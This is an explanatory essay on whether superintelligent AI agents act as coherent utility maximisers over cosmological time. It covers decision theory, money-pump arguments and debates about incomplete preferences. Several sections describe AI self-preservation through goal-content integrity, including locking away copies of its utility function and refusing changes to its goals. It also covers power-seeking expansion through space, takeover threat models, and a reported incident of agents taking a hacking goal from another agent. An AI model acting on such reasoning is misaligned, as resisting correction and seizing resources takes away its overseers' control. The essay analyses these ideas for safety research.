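# Do superintelligent agents act as coherent optimisers over very long time horizons?

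## What it would mean for an agent to pursue one goal over very long times

A coherent optimiser is an agent that has one objective and picks its actions by how well they serve it. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, where it is used to model a rational person. Many researchers also expect it to describe a superintelligent agent, meaning an AI system that outperforms people and large human organisations at almost every intellectual task. They expect such an agent to have some goal and to direct everything within its reach towards that goal for as long as it could.

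In the best-known account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, a system with superhuman skill pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, and seizes power as a step towards it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that for this to happen, the system must both have a wrong goal and remain a coherent optimiser over a long horizon.

### Utility functions and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

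A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Most real choices are between gambles, and for those the theory uses expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain where utility numbers come from. Someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they like the lottery as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's is 0.75.

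The same person can also choose between two gambles. A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A ticket that gives Bangkok with probability 0.8 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the ticket, even though it offers no chance of Cardiff, the person's favourite. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, the gambles' expected utilities become 3 and 3.4, and the agent still takes the ticket.

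Why should anyone rank gambles by an average? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered by starting from preferences alone. They set out four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, that ranking survives when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Whatever two gambles have in common makes no difference.
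- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Even a terrible outcome is worth risking for a small gain if its probability is low enough, as when someone crosses a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

They proved that an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but it need not contain the function or calculate expected utilities.

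People break the axioms in predictable ways. In a puzzle that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is set to zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Yet plenty of people see nothing irrational in holding both preferences.

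Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The usual defence is the money pump argument, which says that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

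Even an agent that satisfies every axiom may be far from the single-minded superintelligence that the prediction describes. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) sets up the theorem so that an "outcome" can be anything from a holiday to a complete history of the world. The axioms also govern one set of preferences at one moment, so an agent could satisfy them today with one utility function and tomorrow with another. The classical picture also assumes unlimited computation. Levine notes that the ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly and compares an exponentially large number of possible histories. A physical machine, however intelligent, can only approximate this.

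### Four properties that share the name "coherence"

Researchers use the word "coherence" for at least four properties, and some of their disagreements come from running these together.

Preference coherence is the property in the theorem: having preferences that satisfy the axioms.

In work produced by a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Hägele and colleagues ran the same model on the same task many times to see how consistent its errors were. They measured its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a repeated mistake. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, notes that a broken model which always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this definition. A model that seldom errs, meanwhile, counts as highly incoherent if its few errors vary. A reply defending the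 paper conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

Goal persistence means keeping the same goal throughout a long task or a long existence. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines it for conversational systems as holding on to objectives through distractions until the system completes them, revises them or lets them expire. Allowing revision matters because an agent that drops a goal for a good reason has not failed in the way a forgetful one has. According to the paper, language models lack goal persistence because they rebuild their objective from the latest prompt at each turn.

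Unity across copies is the degree to which an agent's parts, copies or successors work towards the same goal. The issue hardly arises for a person, but with software it is difficult even to decide what counts as one agent. *The Pando Problem*, an essay, lists several things that "one AI" could refer to, including a single conversation, a trained model with all its conversations, a family of successive models, and a character that developers could move from one model to another. According to *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on liability, what looks like a single agent is already often a group of instances of several models.

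The answer also depends partly on what people tell the system. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues in which the way an AI's identity was framed could change its behaviour. *The Pando Problem* argues that applying the human idea of a self to AI can lead observers to credit one conversation with more stable aims than it has, and to miss cooperation between similar systems.

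An agent can have any of these properties and lack another:

- Imagine a machine whose preferences satisfy all four axioms every day but whose utility function changes at midnight. It has preference coherence without goal persistence, and may spend Tuesday undoing Monday's work.
- A campaigner who gives forty years to one cause, and who also makes the choices in Allais's puzzle, has goal persistence without preference coherence.
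- The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to move at random. A player who follows it has one fixed aim and behaves differently in every game, which is why a commenter on the February critique objected to any measure that treats variation as noise.
- Two copies of one model, bargaining for a buyer and a seller, may each hold firmly to a goal while having no unity at all.

A more capable agent does not automatically have more of each property. Another commenter on the critique gave the example of Google, which can do far more than when it had fewer than ten employees, though its parts are probably less coordinated. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that already scores such properties separately, with scales for a system's stability of purpose, its commitment over time and the consistency of its reasoning.

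### From hours to trillions of years

The standard measure for present systems is the task time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Levine reports that the horizon on a set of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

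People pursue some goals for decades, but philosophers who write about the long-term future consider much longer periods. Nick Beckstead's 2013 argument for the importance of that future, quoted in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), starts from the premise that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. A million years is about 8.8 billion hours, more than 300 million times as long as a 27-hour task.

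Comparing a 27-hour task with a million-year goal by length alone understates the difference between them. The task time horizon measures how long a skilled person would need, and a model may finish much sooner, so completing a 27-hour task doesn't show that the model pursued a goal steadily for 27 hours. Each task is also set by someone else, and the model only has to keep the goal until the task is done. A goal for the next million years has no such stopping point, and the agent would have to keep it while almost everything else about itself and its surroundings changed.

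### The four conditions

For a superintelligent agent to be a coherent optimiser over very long times, four conditions have to hold together.

The agent must have one goal. In the terms used above, its preferences fit a single utility function, and if it consists of many copies or parts, they all serve that function. The goal can be complex, since a function that values ten thousand different things and trades them off in a stable way still counts as one goal.

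The agent must act on the goal consistently. An agent may have a clear goal and still fall short of it through noise, distraction or bad planning, and small errors can build up over a long series of actions.

The agent must care about the far future. Coherence doesn't guarantee this, since an agent that cares only about the next hour can satisfy every coherence axiom. An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future outcomes still affect its choices. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, treat far-sightedness as part of goal-directedness. They measure how well an agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of rewards that occur in only a few situations, since reaching a rare reward usually takes planning across many unrewarded steps. But their test worlds have just ten states, and each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by a tenth, so a reward a hundred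 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth as much as an immediate one. Being far-sighted in such a world therefore falls far short of caring about outcomes a million years away.

Finally, the agent must keep the goal through learning, copying and changes to itself. A system that lasts for a million years will presumably replace its hardware, rewrite its software and send copies to distant places many times. It does not meet this condition if its goal shifts slightly with each change, even if every version pursues its own goal flawlessly.

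An agent that fails one of these conditions may still be dangerous. A commenter on the February critique described an agent that is less coherent than its rival but so much more intelligent that it can disempower the rival permanently. Whether superintelligent agents would be coherent optimisers is therefore a narrower question than whether they would be a threat, though the answer affects what kind of threat to expect.

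### How developers build AI agents today

A programmer gives the textbook maximiser a model of the world and a utility function, and the program searches for the course of action with the highest expected utility. Its goal is the utility function, which anyone can read in the code.

Developers build present AI agents differently. They first train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, which produces a language model. Hägele and colleagues stress that the model at this stage is not an optimiser of anything in the world, and that developers have to train it to act as one. Developers train it further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, and sometimes to have a particular character. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics and programming, a reward function scores the attempts,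 and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a computer for running code, and give it some form of memory, often notes it writes and later rereads. An operator states the task in words.

The reward function is the nearest thing here to a written utility function, but it is part of the training process. Levine notes that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own effective utility function, especially when conditions differ from those in training. The agent's goal on a given day depends on its network, the operator's instructions and whatever else it reads. In a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of AI agents got their goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, and no human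 had set that goal.

Observers also cannot infer the goal from the agent's behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. If such a system does come to behave like the maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that will be the result of training or some later process, since nobody wrote down its utility function.

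## The case that capable agents come to maximise one utility function

Researchers who expect a superintelligent agent to be a coherent optimiser think it will become one whatever its original design. They rarely assume that someone will write it a utility function. Their reason is that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses things it wants, so the agent and its developers have reason to remove the inconsistencies and its competitors have reason to exploit them.

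### Money pumps

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the money pump with taxis. A traveller in California prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each ride to a preferred city.

Suppose the traveller starts in Berkeley with $900. The ride to San Francisco leaves $850, the ride to San Jose leaves $800, and the ride back to Berkeley leaves $750. The traveller is $150 poorer and still prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, so takes the same three rides again. After six circuits the money is gone. The same thing happens to any agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it holds C and each swap costs a cent, it pays to exchange C for B, B for A and A for C, and ends up with C again and three cents less.

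No single ride goes against the traveller's preferences, but staying in Berkeley would have been better than taking all three. Decision theorists call taking all three rides a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan is strictly better. The example assumes that the traveller wants money, or at least something they could have used the money or time for. Any of the six possible rankings of the cities would stop the loop, so the example doesn't settle which city the traveller ought to like best.

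Maximising expected utility requires more than avoiding circular preferences. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky looks for similar losses from violating the other requirements. He starts with a variant of Allais's puzzle, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to being offered the first if a fair coin lands heads, and getting nothing if it lands tails.

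Suppose a switch is set to A. If a coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the toss, someone with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, they prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back to A, so they have spent two cents to end up where they started.

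Inconsistent probabilities lead to losses too. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will swap one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way it lands, because they value that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

By the same reasoning, an agent might have a utility function without knowing it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $10,000 training course that would save a hundred patients, moving the money would save more people. Once moving money can no longer save more lives, the administrator's choices fit a roughly constant price per life, even if the administrator finds the idea of pricing lives offensive.

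Yudkowsky concludes that expected utility is the only account of choice with a large family of theorems behind it. He concedes that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs, and refers readers to formal results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, Wald showed that a rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs or performs worse than a rule that does.

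### Why a capable agent would remove its own inconsistencies

A money pump shows that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money, but not that the agent will correct them, since people often keep wasteful habits. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, gave an influential argument for why an AI system would. He accepted that an AI with a complicated origin has no obligation to obey a list of axioms, and based his case on vulnerabilities, by which he meant anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. Almost every goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy, so almost every agent has a reason to get rid of its vulnerabilities. Omohundro held that an agent with none left must behave as an expected utility maximiser.

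Evolution also removes vulnerabilities, but only those that organisms encounter. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit. A self-improving AI could examine its own design and find such faults before they caused harm. Omohundro therefore expected neural networks, theorem provers and every other kind of system to converge on the same type of agent.

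Omohundro (2009) later added a condition in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, saying that a system will want to eliminate all its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. Some faults are hardly worth repairing. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent which never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or which refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

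Yudkowsky's version on Arbital allows for these costs. He accepts that no physical agent can be perfectly coherent, and claims only that a sufficiently capable agent will look coherent to people. He argues that if an inconsistency is simple enough for a human to predict, a much more capable agent can find it too, and if it does enough damage for humans to care about, the agent will think it worth removing. People should therefore not expect to be able to name a specific mistake that a superintelligence will make. The agent, its programmers or a reinforcement learning procedure would stop the taxi rides simply because they waste $150, even if the agent had never heard of any theorem.

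Yudkowsky also lists ways the prediction could fail. An inconsistency might do no harm, or there might be a better way of making decisions that nobody has discovered. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware and then prevent it from changing itself. The prediction could also fail over very long times, because an inconsistency too slight for people to notice could still matter after thousands of years, though the agent would also have had that long to find it.

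### Why an agent would protect its goal

Coherent preferences don't guarantee that an agent will keep the same goal over time, so goal persistence needs a separate argument. The usual argument starts from the fact that an agent can use only its current goal to decide whether to change that goal.

Suppose a chess robot expects to win 1,000 games next year. Its owner offers to make it value draughts as much as chess, after which it would win 500 games of each. The year would be just as good under the new utility function, but the robot judges the offer by its present one, which counts only chess. It refuses because the change would make the year half as good. Omohundro gives the starker case of a book-loving agent that an arsonist talks into burning books, so that its future self would work against what it now values. He expected AI systems to guard against such changes by copying their utility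 functions and locking the copies away.

Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. It covers only final goals, because any intelligent agent will keep revising its intermediate goals as it learns. He considers it in a sense more fundamental than the motive to survive, because a software agent that can copy itself exactly has little reason to care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goal does.

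Both writers describe exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make a deal, or of taking revenge even when doing so harms itself, to deter attacks. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up too much storage and will probably never be needed. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Omohundro regarded his exceptions as odd cases, but bargains and threats would not be unusual for an agent that shares the universe with others for millions of years, and each could be a reason to alter the goal. The argument also shows only that an agent has a motive to preserve its goal. To succeed, the agent must be able to check that a redesigned version of itself has the same goal, which is a difficult problem in mathematical logic.

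### From an open-ended goal to cosmological time

The goal "win as many games of chess as possible" has no end date and no upper limit, so an agent that protects it will pursue it for as long as there are resources to use. Omohundro remarked that someone might build a chess machine and find that it wanted a spaceship, since most resources are in space.

Bostrom works this out for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. It would need to build and launch only one successful self-replicating probe, because that probe's descendants would build and launch the others. Its infrastructure would spread in a growing sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe put anything more distant out of reach. Even a modest goal might not stop it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, so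 it may go on checking forever if checking has no drawback and it has no better option.

Would an agent that cares less about later years stop at some point? Bostrom thinks not, and a little algebra shows why. Let each year of delay multiply the value of an outcome by *d*, a number below 1. A probe launched in year *t* costs *C* at launch and brings in resources worth *V* after a journey of *L* years. Seen from today, the launch is worth

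*dᵗ* × (*dᴸ* × *V* − *C*).

The launch date affects only the first factor, which is always positive, so if the launch is worthwhile now, the same launch will be worthwhile in a hundred million years.

The length of the journey does matter, though. Light needs 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and over that time a discount of a hundredth of one per cent a year would divide the value of the prize by a number with more than a hundred digits. An agent with this discount rate could keep expanding from star to star for a very long time and still have a short planning horizon, giving no weight to what happens a million years later.

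### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends a weaker claim in reply to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah had observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot twitching on the floor is a perfect maximiser if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Shah inferred that coherence alone doesn't imply anything people would recognise as pursuing a goal.

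Grace agrees that this is logically possible, but thinks the useful question is which behaviour becomes more likely. In one of her examples, an AI assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for one that includes morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. An outsider can always invent a utility function that fits these choices, but if the assistant just wants a good membership at a low price, it is paying for classes it can't attend, and its own preferences give it a reason to change.

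The pressure towards coherence can act through the agent's own efforts to reform, through the people or processes that create it, or through competition with more coherent agents. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes that developers apply this pressure deliberately by adding the axioms of rational choice to a model's training. Part of the proposal uses Afriat's theorem, which gives an exact test of whether choices made under different budgets fit some utility function. The paper warns that a model could pass such tests with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, so developers would still need other training signals.

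Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to stay much as it was, with less internal conflict. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less, as a company does when it stops cycling through chief executives with incompatible plans, so more coherent agents should tend to pursue their goals more forcefully.

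Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although Grace notes that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), also by Grace, lists what an agent needs to make itself coherent. The agent must detect the inconsistency, expect it to cause a large enough loss to be worth fixing, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. It must also have preferences, and coherence arguments do not explain where those come from.

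### Training for long projects

A more practical argument starts from what developers are trying to build. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers work such as a large and novel engineering project, where unexpected obstacles come up all the time. A system that switched to a new goal at each obstacle would seldom finish, so training that rewards finished projects favours systems that return to the same goal.

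Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense and makes no claim about feelings. People might reasonably start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, likewise predicts that AI systems capable of sufficiently impressive work will tend to steer the world reliably towards certain outcomes. Soares adds that the outcome need not be the one the developers intended.

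In a critical review published with Soares's essay, the reviewer accepts the link between long projects and persistence but denies that it makes disaster inevitable. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and choose integrity when the two conflict. Such an agent would be safer, but it could still be a coherent optimiser, since one utility function can give weight to both desires. The reviewer also suggests keeping humans in the loop, which is a more direct challenge because developers would then not train AIs to pursue long projects independently at all.

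Soares's argument best supports the claim that capable agents persist until a project is finished. A builder may overcome every obstacle to finishing a bridge and then start another bridge for a different client. Developers could train an AI to work this way, dropping each goal once the project is done. Even a very long project would not give such an AI a goal of its own that outlasts the work.

### What has to be true

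For a capable agent to end up maximising one utility function over cosmological time, all of the following must hold:

- The agent has preferences about how the world turns out, from its training or from some other source.
- Its inconsistencies cost enough to be worth removing, and the agent, its developers or its competitors are able to remove them.
- An agent that has removed its vulnerabilities really is an expected utility maximiser. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes this step, and an agent that leaves some options unranked may be able to avoid money pumps without having a utility function.
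- The goal has no end date and gives real weight to the distant future.
- The agent can pass on the goal unchanged through every redesign and to every copy, including copies many light years away.
- Rivals, bargains and threats never give it a good enough reason to adopt a different goal.

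## The case that a rational agent needs no utility function

Critics of the money pump argument make two main complaints. One is that every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an agent is a maximiser does not help us predict what it will do. The other is that an agent can avoid every money pump without having a utility function. These complaints are compatible because some function always fits the choices an agent actually makes, but there may be none that fits all of its preferences, including those about choices it never faces.

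### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah's twitching robot is one case of a general construction. For any agent, one can list what it would do after every possible history of the world, then define a utility function that awards one point whenever the agent acts as listed and nothing otherwise. The agent gets a perfect score, whether it runs a company or follows a random number generator. If something could destroy the agent, the function must also permanently stop awarding points after the first departure from the list, because otherwise the agent might depart from it once to survive and collect more points.

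The construction works because it treats an outcome as a complete history, including the agent's own actions. Shah accepts that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be more interesting if an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system cares only about snapshots. He takes the theorem to show that an agent's preferences can be described compactly. Comparing 1,000 outcomes in pairs takes 499,500 judgements, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, 1,000 numbers are enough to describe its preferences between those outcomes and between all gambles over them. The axioms allow any numbers, including ones that describe a harmless or useless agent.

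Shah did not expect anyone to build a superintelligent machine that only twitches, but he argued that this expectation rests on facts about developers, which cannot be derived from any theorem about rational choice. In a reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the logic but argues that if it is useful to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will look goal-directed. The twitching robot's utility function is useless for modelling it, because writing the function down takes as much work as listing the twitches.

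### The reply that agents care about outcomes

The money pump argument is substantive again if we assume, as in the taxi example, that the agent values outcomes that resources can buy. Yudkowsky, who defends this version, says that an AI could in principle value circular trades for their own sake, but that reinforcement learning based on later outcomes would remove that preference, as natural selection does in animals.

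Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, suggested making this precise by defining utility over groups of possible histories of the world. Two histories belong to the same group if no person, market, training procedure or other optimising process is likely to favour one over the other. Two random sequences of twitches then belong to the same group, so no utility function can single out the one the robot produced.

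Critics answer that the argument now depends mostly on this assumption. One imagines a class of teenagers trading on a play stock market who only want the share prices to show their favourite silly numbers. They would pass up easy profits and lose nothing they value. Another participant replied that those pupils would soon run out of play money, after which more consistent traders would set the prices. This is the kind of pressure Grace had in mind, and it affects the market even if no trader wants to be consistent. But it requires competitors, and a superintelligence that had defeated its rivals would no longer face any.

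An agent can also care about both outcomes and its own conduct. For example, a trading program might copy a pure profit-maximiser, except that it makes no trade when the profit-maximiser would break the law. A utility function over actions and situations describes this program. Developers train present systems on outcomes, so Yudkowsky's assumption is reasonable for much of what these systems do, though the graded outcomes are things like a finished program or a correct proof.

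### Ngo's doubts about coherence in a real agent

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Shah and asked what coherence could mean for an agent acting in the real world. The axioms concern hypothetical preferences between known gambles at one moment. To apply them to behaviour over time, we have to decide whether the agent's preferences are about momentary states of the world or about trajectories, meaning whole courses of events.

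Preferences about states can't capture some ordinary goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year doesn't show whether the author has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Preferences about trajectories allow this goal, but they also allow a traveller to like going round in circles, and then no sequence of actions can count as incoherent.

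A further difficulty is that an agent never returns to exactly the same state. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later is in a different state the second time, because they remember refusing, so the two choices need not be inconsistent, though we would normally call them that. Observers also don't know what the agent believes, and a strange enough starting belief can justify any action. We could ignore differences that people find trivial and rule out unreasonable beliefs, but the definition of coherence would then depend on human judgement rather than on the mathematics. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

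Goals for the very long term are often about how events unfold rather than a final state, because they involve keeping something going. But a commenter on Ngo's essay argued that the more distant an agent's goal is, the more of its present actions are only means to an end, so its behaviour should look more like that of an agent that values states. The axioms allow an agent's utility function to change over time, but the commenter also argued that an agent that foresees a change could bargain with its future self and merge the two functions. Ngo said he needed to think about this.

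### What the theorems state

Even if an agent cares about outcomes, does it lose anything by having no utility function? Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has proved that it does. By a coherence theorem he means a result showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated plans unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He went through the results that people usually cite:

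- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey show that preferences which satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility. Savage's version also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. None of them mentions exploitation or loss.
- Dutch book arguments, such as the one about the coin and the apples, constrain the agent's beliefs and leave its preferences free.
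- Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions behave like probabilities. It also has nothing to do with preferences.
- Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro rules out circular preferences and then concludes that the agent ranks all its options in a single order, but an agent without circular preferences can still leave many pairs of options unranked.

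Shah objected to the essay's title and offered a small theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no series of switches can return it to its starting world with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that this does not show that the agent has a utility function, and Shah himself had pointed out that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. They eventually agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

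### Indifference and preferential gaps

The disagreement is therefore about completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Choosing one option doesn't show that an agent satisfies this axiom, because it may have picked arbitrarily, and an arbitrary pick doesn't show that it values the options equally.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, because adding a dollar to one pot would make them prefer it. The same person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. This is a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness. No utility function can describe that agent's preferences, because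 two options with no preference between them would need the same number, and raising one number by any amount would create a preference.

### The money pump for completeness

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with preferential gaps. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. It knows in advance that it will face these choices:

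- At the first node the agent has A. It can keep A, which ends the game, or exchange it for B and go on.
- At the second node the agent has B. It can keep B or exchange it for A-minus.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus, so nothing in its preferences counts against either exchange. If it makes both exchanges, it ends up with only the egg when it could have kept the egg and the dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would avoid this loss. It would consider A and B equally good, so it would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second exchange.

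Thornley answers that the agent's preferences permit both exchanges but do not require them. The taxi traveller prefers the next city at every step, so refusing a ride would go against a preference. The egg's owner can stop at either node without going against any preference. It therefore needs only a policy for choices its preferences leave open. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. At the second node the agent has turned down A, and A-minus is worse than A, so it keeps the album.

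Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can work out what it would choose later and take this into account now. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The policy can go against the agent's preferences only if it rules out Y and leaves Z when the agent prefers Y to Z. But the policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have taken X and never reached the choice between Y and Z.

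An agent that lasts for a million years won't know all its future trades. Thornley says that if it then follows a dominated plan, we can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences. An agent with complete preferences can also give up something good and find only worse options later. Unlike a utility function, though, the policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. Copies of the agent that don't share this record could be money-pumped as a group. One copy could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and another, unaware of that trade, could trade the album for the egg.

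### Gustafsson's and Petersen's results

In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money pump arguments, one for each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. He discusses Chang's pump as an argument for completeness, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, none of the others applies to an agent with preferential gaps. Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires, whereas Yudkowsky and Omohundro were predicting what advanced AI systems will do. An agent might be irrational by Gustafsson's standard and still never lose anything in practice.

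Thornley's policy is a sketch, but Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a 2023 article from a training programme for alignment researchers, gives formal theorems about agents with preferential gaps. Petersen supplies a rule for choosing between plans and argues that an agent following it could not have done better, given what it knew and valued. The result holds for decision sequences of any size or complexity, even if the agent's model of the world is wrong.

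### Would the agent gain by completing its preferences?

Petersen was responding to the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth once gave the example of an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, and so never trades one for the other. He saw nothing wrong with such an agent, but in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he reports that Nate Soares convinced him otherwise. He and Lorell now argue that the agent can do strictly better, by its original preferences, if it commits to a more complete set of preferences or rewrites itself to have one.

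We can picture the agent as a committee of two members, each with a utility function and the power to veto any trade. A coin toss will decide which of two trades the committee is offered. One is worth +3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other is the reverse. Without an agreement, the committee refuses both. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. From then on, the committee acts as though it were maximising the sum of their utilities.

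Petersen argues that the theorems rule out such a gain, since no other sequence of actions would predictably make the agent better off by its own standards. An agent that compares whole plans would already plan to accept both trades, and could do so without changing its preferences. Wentworth's further worry about this answer is that if the agent chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, it may behave from then on as if its preferences were complete.

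The difference between them therefore depends largely on how far ahead the agent can plan. An agent that foresees every trade might fix a plan covering all of them and look just like a maximiser, while one that keeps meeting options it never imagined would still have gaps in its preferences about those options. Some gaps may also not fit the committee model. A commenter described a man who is going to have children and will love whichever ones he has. Today, before they are born, he considers all the possible children equally good, but once he has them he would refuse a reward for going back and having different ones. Many parents would think he should not commit himself today to accepting that reward.

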